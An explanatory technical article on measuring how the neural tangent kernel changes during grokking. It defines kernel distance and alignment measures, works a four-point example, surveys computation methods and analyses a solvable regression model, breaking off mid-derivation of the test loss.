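# Measuring how the neural tangent kernel changes during grokking: kernel distance, kernel alignment and their timing

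## What is grokking, and why measure a kernel during it?

In grokking, a neural network's performance on unseen test examples improves long after its performance on the training examples has become nearly perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named this pattern in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic.

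Most later studies use modular addition, in which the network must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. With p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13. There are p² possible input pairs, or 9,409 for p = 97. The experimenter picks a share of these pairs at random for training and keeps the rest as a test set. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, so the input does not show that 51 is next to 50, and it returns one score for each of the p possible answers. A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing them one at a time, but this does not help on the test pairs, where a random guess is right about once in 97 tries.

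The best-known curve in the 2022 paper comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. For a network that receives only labels for the numbers, division is closely related to addition. Leaving zero aside, every remainder modulo a prime p is a power of one fixed number, so multiplication and division modulo p are addition and subtraction modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled.

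The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues also trained on different shares of the table for another task, composing permutations of five objects. When the share was around 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. The delay therefore has no fixed length, and grokking onset, the training step at which test accuracy begins its late rise, depends on the threshold a study adopts.

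Accuracy curves do not show what happens inside the network during the plateau. One explanation is that the network first behaves like a much simpler method with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and generalizes only when that measure changes. The tangent kernel expresses this measure as a matrix, which researchers can compute at any point in training.

### The tangent kernel

For a small change Δw in a network's weights w, the output f for an input x changes almost in proportion:

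f(w + Δw, x) ≈ f(w, x) + ∇f(w, x) · Δw

The gradient ∇f(w, x) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Gradient descent on the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)², with training inputs xᵢ, labels yᵢ and step size η, makes the change Δw = −η Σᵢ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(w, xᵢ). Put this into the expansion, and the output at any input, seen or unseen, moves by

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

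*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the tangent kernel, K. K is large for two inputs when a weight change that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. For a network with p outputs and n training examples, the full kernel is a matrix with np rows, one for each example-output pair.

Suppose that K keeps its initial value K₀ throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the solution in closed form. With X for the training inputs taken together, y for their labels and f₀ for the initial outputs, the training errors shrink exponentially and the prediction settles down:

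fₜ(X) − y = exp(−ηK₀t) (f₀(X) − y)

f(x) → f₀(x) + K₀(x, X) K₀(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Kernel regression finds one coefficient for each training example so that the weighted similarities reproduce the labels, then applies the same coefficients to new inputs. The similarities are fixed before the first training step, so the labels don't affect them.

The exponential also determines which patterns in the labels are learned first. An eigenvector of K₀(X, X) is a pattern of outputs over the training set that the kernel matrix only rescales, and the error along it decays at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If the labels lie mostly along patterns with small eigenvalues, regression with that kernel learns them slowly and tends to generalize badly unless it has a lot of data.

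Modular addition is hard for any fixed kernel of this kind. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a kernel method that treats the input symbols interchangeably, as the kernel of a freshly initialized network does, cannot reach small error on the task unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. This is because the true addition table is exactly as hard for such a method as every table made by renaming the symbols, and the method cannot do well on all of them. They also proved that the kernel of a wide enough network can still fit the training set perfectly. This combination of perfect fit and poor generalization matches the first phase of grokking.

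### Lazy training and feature learning

Whether the kernel stays constant during training depends on the network's width. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width and varies at finite width. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, and found that the kernel's relative change was roughly inversely proportional to the width.

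Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is only one route to this behavior. Their term lazy training covers any run in which the network and its linear approximation around the initial weights follow nearly the same path until training stops. The tangent kernel then stays nearly constant, and the network acts as a linear model in its parameters, though it may still be a nonlinear function of its input. For squared loss, a sufficient condition is that the following number is much smaller than one:

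κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at initialization. The first factor is the distance the outputs must travel to reach the labels, and D²f measures how fast the gradients turn as the weights move. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared first derivative by α², so κ falls as 1/α, provided the initial output stays bounded. A tiny movement of the weights is then enough to bring the outputs to the labels, and the gradients barely turn on the way. Large initial weights have the same effect. In a q-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ to the power q. In a very wide network, many units share the correction, and under the usual scaling each moves very little.

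In feature learning, or rich training, the tangent kernel and the network's internal representations change with the data. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, puts lazy and rich training at the two ends of a scale set by the size of the updates to the hidden representations, and finite-width networks pass smoothly from one end to the other. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), a study of deep linear networks, instead defines learning as lazy when the kernel is constant and rich when it is not. Taken literally, that definition makes practically every real network rich, so it is more useful to ask how far the kernel has moved, and by when.

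### The lazy-to-rich hypothesis as a prediction about timing

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the memorizing phase of grokking is lazy training. In their account, the network first fits the data much as kernel regression with K₀ would, then leaves the lazy regime, learns features and finds a solution that generalizes. They expect grokking when the initial kernel matches the labels poorly, the network starts out lazy, and the training set is large enough to learn from but not so large that training and test loss fall together. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes a similar first stage, in which the top layer temporarily fits the data using random hidden features. The hidden units begin to learn their own features only afterwards.

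Much of the early evidence came from varying the output scale α. In a polynomial regression model, Kumar and colleagues got longer delays with larger α and no grokking at all with small α, and α also controlled the delay in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, varied α in one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. When they divided the learning rate by α², a correction that suits squared loss and plain gradient descent, larger scales delayed grokking, but the sizes of the weight updates differed widely between runs. When they held the learning rate fixed, the updates stayed comparable and smaller scales delayed grokking instead. Because the effect of α reverses with the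 learning-rate rule, varying α can't establish whether a network was lazy, and measuring the kernel is a more direct test.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) describe a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which representation learning does not begin until grokking onset. On this reading, measurements should show that K stays near K₀ during memorization and throughout the plateau, then moves when test performance improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, adds that the kernel also aligns better with the target in the rich phase. This is an additional claim, because a kernel can move a long way without becoming more useful for the task.

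The researchers who proposed the hypothesis claim less than its strict reading. Kumar and colleagues report that the loss of a one-layer transformer quickly departed from that of its linear approximation even though the network grokked, and they describe the lazy-to-rich transition as a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. Mohamadi and colleagues hold that their networks leave the kernel regime only after overfitting, which leaves open whether the kernel changes before test accuracy rises.

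Testing the hypothesis therefore requires knowing when the network fits the training data, when the kernel changes, and when test performance begins to improve. If the kernel has already changed substantially by the time training accuracy reaches 100%, the network did not memorize as a fixed-kernel method, and the first half of the hypothesis fails for that run. If the kernel changes during the plateau, while test accuracy is still flat, memorization may well have been lazy, but the strict reading is wrong. The change could be an early stage of generalization or of no use on test inputs. If the kernel changes when test performance begins to improve, that would support the strict reading, although the timing alone cannot show that the kernel's change caused the improvement.

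Grokking can also occur without any change in the kernel. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) showed in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that grokking can occur in linear models on linear tasks, and the tangent kernel of a model that is linear in its parameters cannot change. So a late rise in test accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of feature learning.

The kernel's date is the hardest of the three to fix, because its change is a curve and the kernel starts close to K₀ even in a network that will end up far from lazy. Chizat and colleagues note that a network and its linear approximation generally follow similar paths early in training, so a small kernel change after ten steps is much less informative than the value when the network fits the training data. Conventions for dating accuracy curves differ. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) describes fitting the same S-shaped function to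 the training and test curves and taking the point of halfway accuracy on each. Chou and colleagues divide training into four stages, with boundaries where training accuracy reaches 100%, where test accuracy begins its late rise and where that rise ends. The halfway point comes later than the onset of the rise, so a kernel change that seems to lead grokking by the halfway convention may only coincide with its onset.

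### Dating the improvement by loss or by accuracy

Loss depends on the numerical values of the outputs, while accuracy depends only on which output is largest. For a single test example, accuracy stays at zero while the correct answer's score rises toward the highest wrong score, and becomes one when it passes that score. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, use this to explain how smooth growth in the kernel can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. If many test examples become correct at about the same kernel strength, accuracy jumps even though nothing inside the network changed suddenly. Levi and colleagues similarly warn that in their linear models the sharp rise can be just an artifact of the accuracy measure.

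Kumar and colleagues plotted both loss and accuracy for a single run, in which a two-layer network learned addition modulo a small prime. Training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), when training loss was about 0.06 and still falling. Test loss was already changing during this period, while test accuracy stayed flat. Test loss dropped below 0.06 at around 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, as test accuracy rose. In Power and colleagues' division run, held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. The network's outputs on unseen entries were changing throughout that time, but the accuracy curve showed almost none of this change.

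Regression tasks add a further complication because "accuracy" there means landing within some chosen distance of the right value. On a task in which one network learns to imitate another, Kumar and colleagues found that the same run seemed to grok under some choices of that distance and not under others, while its training and test losses fell together throughout. They reasonably conclude that loss is the measure to study, but Mohamadi and colleagues compare the kernel's change with accuracy curves, and the four stages of Chou and colleagues are also stages of accuracy. A kernel that changes before test accuracy rises may be changing just as test loss starts to fall, so a finding that the kernel "moves first" holds only for the measure used to date the improvement.

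## How are kernel distance and kernel alignment defined and computed?

When the kernel appears to change also depends on the measure used. Researchers compute the tangent kernel at a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the network's weights) and reduce each large matrix to a single number that they can plot beside the accuracy curves. Kernel distance compares the current kernel with an earlier one, while kernel alignment compares it with the labels.

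### The formulas

Take n inputs and a network with one output, so that the kernel is an n × n matrix. Write Kₜ for the kernel at step t and K₀ for the initial kernel. For two matrices, ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ = √⟨A, A⟩ is the Frobenius norm, the ordinary length of a matrix when one reads its entries as one long list. The Frobenius kernel distance is

‖Kₜ − K₀‖

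and many authors divide it by ‖K₀‖ to get a relative change. It grows when the pattern of similarities changes, but also when every entry is simply multiplied by the same factor. The cosine kernel distance removes the effect of that factor:

1 − ⟨Kₜ, K₀⟩ / (‖Kₜ‖ ‖K₀‖)

Kernel distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, each treated as a list of entries. Chou and colleagues give this formula when they discuss an earlier study of grokking by Zheng and colleagues. The distance is zero when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, and it cannot exceed one because the inner product of two kernel matrices is never negative.

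A short identity connects the two distances. If the norm of the kernel has grown by a factor r = ‖Kₜ‖ / ‖K₀‖, and d is the cosine distance, then

(‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖)² = (r − 1)² + 2rd

The term (r − 1)² comes only from growth in the kernel's scale. That scale changes with the size of the weights, so a large Frobenius distance may mostly reflect a change in weight norm.

Kernel-target alignment is older than the tangent kernel. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), wanted a way to choose a kernel for a task without training anything. They argued that for labels of +1 and −1 the ideal kernel is yyᵀ, the matrix whose entry is 1 for two inputs with the same label and −1 for two inputs with different labels. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the actual kernel and this ideal one:

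A = ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖yyᵀ‖) = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖)

The numerator adds up the similarities of all same-label pairs and subtracts those of all different-label pairs. With more than two classes, a matrix with 1 for same-class pairs and 0 for different-class pairs replaces yyᵀ.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, first removes the mean from both matrices. Let u be the vector of n ones. The centering matrix is H = I − uuᵀ/n, and the product HKH subtracts from each entry of K the means of its row and its column, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. This has the same effect as subtracting the average feature vector from every input before taking inner products. For two matrices K and L,

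CKA(K, L) = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖)

With L = yyᵀ this is a centered version of kernel-target alignment. With L = K₀ it compares two kernels and involves no labels.

*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) introduced the centered version because the original could give misleading values. In the paper's example, the points of one class all sit at −1 on a line, those of the other all sit at +1, and the kernel is x · x′ + 1. The classes are trivial to separate in any proportion, yet the uncentered alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), where α is the share of points in one class. This gives 0.71 for equal classes and 0.91 when nine points in ten belong to one class. The centered alignment is 1 throughout. The uncentered alignment is lower because the "+ 1" raises every entry of the kernel equally and carries no information about the classes.

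They also measured how well centered and uncentered alignment correlated with the accuracy of a set of kernels on five datasets. For centered alignment, the correlation was at least 0.94 on all five. Uncentered alignment did nearly as well on three and somewhat worse on a fourth, but on the fifth, Splice, its correlation was −0.45, compared with 0.95 for centered alignment.

The 2001 paper also offered a proof that high alignment guarantees a classifier with low error. Cortes and colleagues report that this proof is wrong and prove a similar result for centered alignment. Low alignment, however, doesn't rule out a good classifier. Chou and colleagues describe two classes whose averages differ slightly along one direction, while the points of both classes vary enormously along another. This irrelevant variation dominates the kernel, so the alignment is low, but based on the means and variances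 they give, a straight line would still classify about 84% of the points correctly.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought CKA to neural network research, using it to compare layers with each other and networks trained from different starting weights. In this use, K and L are matrices of inner products between hidden activations. CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but not under every invertible linear transformation (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019). This sensitivity is useful because, as Kornblith and colleagues showed, a statistic invariant to all such transformations could not measure meaningful similarity between representations with more dimensions than data points. Such a statistic would also miss the stretching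 of some directions relative to others, which is how feature learning changes a kernel.

Authors use the name "CKA" inconsistently. Kumar and colleagues define it as yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²), evaluated on test inputs. This formula has no centering, so it is actually the 2001 alignment. Centering matters in their polynomial regression task because the labels are squares and so never negative. A third of the labels' mean square comes from their average, so the uncentered value depends partly on how well the kernel represents a constant.

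| Measure | Uses labels? | Ignores overall scale? | Ignores a constant added to every entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius kernel distance | No | No | No |
| Cosine kernel distance | No | Yes | No |
| Kernel-target alignment (uncentered) | Yes | Yes | No |
| CKA with the labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CKA with the initial kernel | No | Yes | Yes |

### A worked example with four points

Take four inputs with labels y = (1, 1, −1, −1), and let the initial kernel be the identity matrix I, so that each input is similar only to itself. Let z = (1, −1, 1, −1) be a grouping that has nothing to do with the labels, and u = (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose that training turns I into one of four kernels:

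- 3I, in which every entry is three times as large;
- I + yyᵀ, in which inputs with the same label have become similar and inputs with different labels dissimilar;
- I + zzᵀ, in which the same has happened for the wrong grouping;
- I + uuᵀ, in which every pair has become more similar by the same amount. A trainable bias on the output contributes exactly this kind of term, because its gradient is 1 for every input.

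| Kernel | Frobenius distance from I | Cosine distance from I | Uncentered alignment | Centered alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 3I | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| I + yyᵀ | 4 | 0.244 | 0.945 | 0.962 |
| I + zzᵀ | 4 | 0.244 | 0.189 | 0.192 |
| I + uuᵀ | 4 | 0.244 | 0.189 | 0.577 |

In the row for I + yyᵀ, the difference from I is yyᵀ, which has sixteen entries of +1 or −1, so its norm is 4. The new kernel has four diagonal entries of 2 and twelve other entries of +1 or −1, so its norm is √28. Its inner product with I is 8 and the norm of I is 2, so their cosine is 8 / (2√28) = 0.756 and the kernel distance is 1 − 0.756 = 0.244. Its inner product with yyᵀ is 20, so its alignment with yyᵀ is 20 / (4√28) = 0.945.

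All four kernels are the same Frobenius distance from I, although only one reflects anything about the labels and another is just 3I. Even for I + yyᵀ, growth in the kernel's norm accounts for about two thirds of the squared distance. In the decomposition above, the relative distance squared is 4, of which (r − 1)² contributes 2.71 and 2rd contributes 1.29.

The cosine distance correctly gives zero for 3I, but it has the same value for the right grouping, the wrong grouping and the constant.

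Uncentered alignment singles out I + yyᵀ, but it falls from 0.5 to 0.189 for both I + zzᵀ and I + uuᵀ. The drop is misleading for I + uuᵀ, because adding a constant to every entry does not favor one grouping of the inputs over another. Centering removes this drop, so the alignment for I + uuᵀ stays at 0.577. However, centered alignment misses the change in two kernels entirely.

A large constant in the kernel can also keep the cosine distance small when the kernel has changed in a useful way. If the initial kernel is I + 10uuᵀ and training adds yyᵀ, the cosine distance is only 0.005, compared with 0.244 when the initial kernel is I. One minus the CKA of the two kernels is 0.222 in both cases. Large constants are likely to be common in practice because ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the inner products of their activations are never negative and usually share a large common part.

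### Alignment as a learning speed

Alignment has a more concrete meaning in one idealized case, which Chou and colleagues work out. Freeze every layer of a network except the final linear one, called the readout, and train a fresh readout on the frozen features. Put the features of the n inputs into the columns of a matrix Φ, the labels into the columns of Y, and call the readout weights W. The loss is

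ℓ = ‖WΦ − Y‖² / 2n

Let R = WΦ − Y be the matrix of errors, and let K = ΦᵀΦ be the matrix of inner products between features. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate dW/dt = −RΦᵀ/n. The features are fixed, so the errors change at the rate dR/dt = (dW/dt)Φ = −RK/n, and the loss at the rate

dℓ/dt = ⟨R, dR/dt⟩ / n = −⟨K, RᵀR⟩ / n²

If the readout starts at zero, the initial errors are R = −Y, so the loss begins to fall at the rate ⟨K, YᵀY⟩ / n². This inner product is the numerator of kernel-target alignment. For a single output with labels of ±1, the rate is yᵀKy / n².

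The result assumes that the features stay frozen, the loss is the squared loss, the steps are infinitesimal, and the readout starts at zero. For the numerator of the centered alignment to give the same number, the features must also average to zero over the inputs. Chou and colleagues also assume balanced classes, which they write as the condition that each row of Y sums to zero. One-hot labels, which mark the correct class with a 1 and all others with a 0, never meet this condition, because each row sums to the number of examples in its class. The derivation doesn't need the condition, because when the features average to zero, centering leaves K unchanged, and centering the labels as well doesn't change the inner product.

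The proportionality holds only for the numerator. In the four-point example, the initial rates are 0.25 for I, 0.75 for 3I, 1.25 for I + yyᵀ, and 0.25 for both I + zzᵀ and I + uuᵀ. A readout would therefore begin to learn the labels three times as fast with 3I as with I, although the two kernels have the same alignment. It would begin equally fast with I + zzᵀ and I, although the alignment of I + zzᵀ is less than half that of I. Alignment measures this initial speed relative to the overall size of the kernel, so it can fall when the kernel grows in irrelevant directions, even if the speed in the relevant direction does not drop.

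How fast the network learns in the middle of a run depends on its current errors, through ⟨K, RᵀR⟩, so label alignment doesn't measure it. On the plateau, the training errors are close to zero. Label alignment at that checkpoint describes how fast a new readout would learn if trained from scratch. With cross-entropy loss, even this interpretation is approximate, because the errors don't depend linearly on the outputs.

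### Computing the kernel at a checkpoint

To compute the kernel, one loads the saved weights, picks a set of inputs and calculates the Jacobian J. This matrix has one row for each output at each input, and the row contains the gradient of that output with respect to every weight. The kernel is K = JJᵀ.

Computing the full kernel can require too much memory. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025), which uses the kernel to look for features in trained networks, gives the example of 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 classes. The Jacobian then has 10¹³ entries and takes 40,000 GB at four bytes each, while the kernel takes only 40 GB. In small grokking experiments, the kernel can be larger than the Jacobian. For addition modulo 97 with every input pair included, the kernel has 97³ = 912,673 rows and would take about 3,300 GB.

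Researchers reduce this computation in several ways, some of which change what is measured. The simplest is to use fewer inputs. Lin also distinguishes two ways to represent the kernel of a network with many outputs as ordinary matrices. A per-class kernel uses the gradients of a single output, which gives an n × n matrix for each class. A flattened kernel keeps all the input-output pairs, including the interactions between different outputs, so it doesn't reduce the computation. Researchers can also use only the gradients with respect to one layer's weights. The full kernel is the sum of these layerwise kernels because the inner product of two gradients is a sum over weights.

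The readout layer's kernel can be computed with only a forward pass. Each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden features φ(x), so its gradient with respect to its own readout weights is φ(x). The last-layer kernel is therefore φ(x) · φ(x′), repeated once for each output. Chou and colleagues track the alignment of this kernel on training and test inputs separately.

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, write out how this part relates to the whole:

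K(x, x′) = W K_hidden(x, x′) Wᵀ + (φ(x) · φ(x′)) I

K_hidden contains the gradients of the hidden features with respect to the weights below them. If training changed only the readout weights W, the last-layer kernel would stay the same, but the full kernel would change because W appears twice in its other term. The formula assumes that the readout shares no weights with earlier layers. In Chou and colleagues' fully connected network for permutation composition, the readout reuses the weights that encode the inputs, so the last-layer kernel omits the effect those weights have on the outputs through the input encoding.

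Other methods give the exact kernel with less computation. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares three methods. The standard one computes the gradients for all inputs and multiplies them together, which takes time proportional to N²O²P for N inputs, O outputs and P parameters. The first alternative multiplies the kernel by one vector at a time. A backward pass through the network computes Jᵀv, and a forward pass multiplies the result by J to give Kv. This avoids the slow multiplication of gradients but needs about N²O passes, so it suits networks with many outputs and fast forward passes.

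The other alternative uses the repetition inside the gradients. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for an input is built from two vectors: the activations that enter the layer, and the derivatives of the output with respect to the values that leave it. The layer's contribution to the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' activations multiplied by the inner product of their derivatives. This avoids writing out the gradient for every weight, which saves a factor of roughly the layer's width in this step. Novak and colleagues report speed-ups of orders of magnitude, and this was often the only method that could produce the full kernel for large image classifiers with 1,000 classes. The kernel matrix still has to fit in memory, since none of these methods makes it smaller.

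The pseudo-NTK makes the kernel smaller. Mohamadi and colleagues replace the network's O outputs with their sum divided by √O and compute the kernel of that single number. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, this cuts the memory needed from more than 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes. They prove that the approximation's relative error at initialization shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width.

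This guarantee does not cover trained networks. In their experiments, the Frobenius norm of the difference between the approximate and exact kernels grew during training, although kernel regression with either one soon gave almost the same predictions. A distance curve based on the pseudo-NTK therefore reflects both real changes in the kernel and a growing approximation error. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy call for further caution because the loss's error signal, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot labels, always sums to zero across the classes. It has no component along the sum of the outputs, which is the only direction the pseudo-NTK measures.

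Often one doesn't need the whole kernel matrix. Lin finds the leading eigenvectors of a large kernel with Lanczos iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the kernel by vectors and builds a small matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of the original. Lin uses 2k multiplications to get the top k eigenvectors, computing each product as J(Jᵀv) so that neither J nor K has to be stored. The numerator of alignment takes only one backward pass, because it equals ‖Jᵀy‖² and Jᵀy is the gradient of the sum of all outputs weighted by their labels. The norm in the denominator is harder to compute, but one can estimate it from the average of ‖Kv‖² over random vectors v with entries of ±1.

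### Choices that can change the curve

Two researchers can save the same checkpoints, use the same formula and still draw different curves.

A kernel can align differently with the labels on training inputs than on test inputs, and the alignment gap uses this difference to detect overfitting. But alignment also depends on the number of inputs. Every input is perfectly similar to itself and shares its own label, so the diagonal of the kernel matrix always contributes to alignment, and Cristianini and colleagues warned that it has too much weight in small samples. For the identity kernel and C classes of equal size, the centered alignment on n inputs is √((C − 1)/(n − 1)). One of Chou and colleagues' permutation tasks has 120 classes, 6,000 training pairs and 8,400 held-out pairs. If one used all the pairs, the identity kernel would have alignments of about 0.141 and 0.119, a gap of about 0.02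 caused only by the difference in sample size. Using equal numbers of training and test inputs removes this artifact.

Regardless of the number of inputs, kernel alignment also leaves out the similarities between training and test inputs, through which training changes the test outputs. Alignment on training inputs uses only similarities within the training set, and alignment on test inputs uses only similarities within the test set. Both could be perfect even if every training input had zero similarity to every test input, in which case fitting the training data would not change the test outputs.

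Sample size may even affect when the kernel appears to stop changing. Using the full CIFAR-10 dataset, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernels of some networks were still changing after epoch 50 and up to about epoch 150, contrary to an earlier study by Fort and colleagues that used 500 images. However, Mohamadi and colleagues inferred the change from the accuracy of kernel regression, so sample size may not fully explain the difference.

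Distance from K₀ measures how far the kernel is from its starting point, not how much it is changing. In the four-point example, let q = (1, −1, −1, 1) and suppose that the kernel goes from I + zzᵀ to I + qqᵀ. Its distance from I stays the same by either measure, and so does its alignment with the labels. Yet the cosine distance between the two kernels is 0.571, more than twice the distance of either from I. Comparing neighboring checkpoints would reveal this change, but the measured distance then depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Chou and colleagues save about 200 checkpoints per run, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. In a 10,000-epoch run, neighboring checkpoints are about 5 epochs apart near epoch 100 and about 450 apart near the end, so a kernel that changed at a constant rate would seem to speed up.

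In a small transformer without layer normalization, which keeps activations at a standard size, Lin found that the layerwise kernels differed in size by orders of magnitude and that the largest ones dominated the sum. In the four-point example, suppose one layer contributes a constant 100I while another changes from I to I + yyᵀ. The second layer's alignment rises from 0.5 to 0.945, but the summed kernel's alignment rises only from 0.5 to 0.515, and its cosine distance from its starting point is under 0.001. A flat curve for the full kernel is therefore weak evidence that no layer has learned features.

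**Which optimizer.** The tangent kernel describes how plain gradient descent changes the outputs. Kumar and colleagues note that almost every paper on grokking has used AdamW instead, and that theorists understand its behavior much less well. Leaving momentum aside, an adaptive optimizer divides the loss gradient for each weight by a running estimate of its typical size. If D is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the outputs respond through

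K_D(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · D⁻¹∇f(x′)

and not through the plain kernel K. Because D changes during training, K_D can change while K stays the same. The division also reduces the influence of weights with large gradients, so a layer that dominates K may count for much less in K_D. Weight decay, which AdamW applies separately, adds another change to each output, proportional to −w · ∇f(x). This term doesn't depend on the errors, so it goes on moving the outputs after the network has fitted its training data.

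## What happens to the kernel in a model simple enough to solve?

In most networks, researchers can follow the tangent kernel only by computing it at each checkpoint. Kumar and colleagues built a small regression model in which two averages over the weights determine both the kernel and the test loss at every step, so they can see exactly how the kernel and the loss are related.

### The model and its kernel

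Each input x is a list of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/D, so its length is close to 1. The network has N hidden units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_N. Unit i computes wᵢ · x and applies the activation φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h², where ε is a small positive number. The output is the average over the units, multiplied by the scale α:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

The target is y(x) = ½(β · x)², which depends on the input only through its component along one fixed vector β. The readout weights stay at 1, and training changes only the wᵢ. Kumar and colleagues kept the readout fixed because this simplifies the model and grokking still occurs.

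Two statistics summarize the weights, their mean and their matrix of second moments:

w̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ and M = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

Expanding the activation gives

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

so w̄ sets the linear part of the network's function and M sets the quadratic part. The target has only a quadratic part.

The kernel follows in one more step. The gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ is (α/N)(1 + ε wᵢ · x)x. Taking the inner product of these gradients at x and x′ and summing over the units gives

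K(x, x′) = (x · x′) [1 + ε w̄ · (x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′]

apart from a constant factor α²/N. Kumar and colleagues leave this factor out, which has no effect on alignment, cosine distance or relative Frobenius distance.

### A kernel biased toward linear functions

In a wide network with random initial weights, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix. The initial kernel is therefore

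K₀(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

The first term lets kernel regression fit linear functions of the input, and the second lets it fit quadratic ones. The second term is much weaker because it is multiplied by ε² and because x · x′ is usually only about 1/√D.

Eigenvalues make the comparison exact. A function g has eigenvalue λ if averaging K₀(x, x′)g(x) over the whole distribution of inputs x gives λg(x′). For a single coordinate xᵢ, the linear term gives λ = 1/D. For a product xᵢxⱼ of two different coordinates, only the squared term contributes. The product appears twice in the expansion of (x · x′)², and each appearance contributes ε²/D², so λ = 2ε²/D².

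The main text of the paper prints 2ε/D² here, with a single power of ε, while the derivation in its appendix gives 2ε²/D². The appendix derivation is right. The initial kernel contains ε only as ε², so the eigenvalue of a quadratic function cannot be proportional to ε. The sum of all the eigenvalues confirms this, because it must equal the average of K₀(x, x), which is 1 + ε²(1 + 2/D). The D linear functions contribute 1. There are D(D + 1)/2 − 1 independent quadratic functions with eigenvalue 2ε²/D², and one more, |x|², with eigenvalue ε²(1 + 2/D)/D. Together these quadratic functions contribute exactly ε²(1 + 2/D). (The appendix drops a factor ε² from the eigenvalue of |x|², a separate slip.)

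With D = 100 and ε = 0.05, the linear eigenvalue is 0.01 and the quadratic one is 0.0000005, so regression with the initial kernel learns linear functions 20,000 times as fast as most quadratic ones. The misprinted formula would give a ratio of 1,000.

The correction also changes Kumar and colleagues' estimate of how many examples a lazy network needs. They take this number to be about one over the quadratic eigenvalue, which becomes D²/(2ε²) instead of D²/(2ε). The corrected figure is still rough. The initial kernel's functions contain only D linear terms and D(D + 1)/2 quadratic ones, so unregularized regression run to a perfect fit recovers the target from D(D + 3)/2 examples, or 5,150 when D = 100, whatever ε is. A small ε mainly makes the fit slower. By either estimate, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features can learn the target from far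 fewer. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect grokking when the number of examples lies between D and D².

A poorly matched initial kernel K₀ also makes it harder for the network to stay lazy. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance the weights must move to fit the labels y is about yᵀK₀⁻¹y, which is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors of K₀ with small eigenvalues. The linear approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their initial values, so if the task is hard enough for the initial kernel, the approximation fails before the network fits the labels.

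### The three parts of the test loss

The network's error is ½xᵀ(ββᵀ − αεM)x − α w̄ · x. Averaging its square over the Gaussian inputs gives the test loss:

L = ¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D

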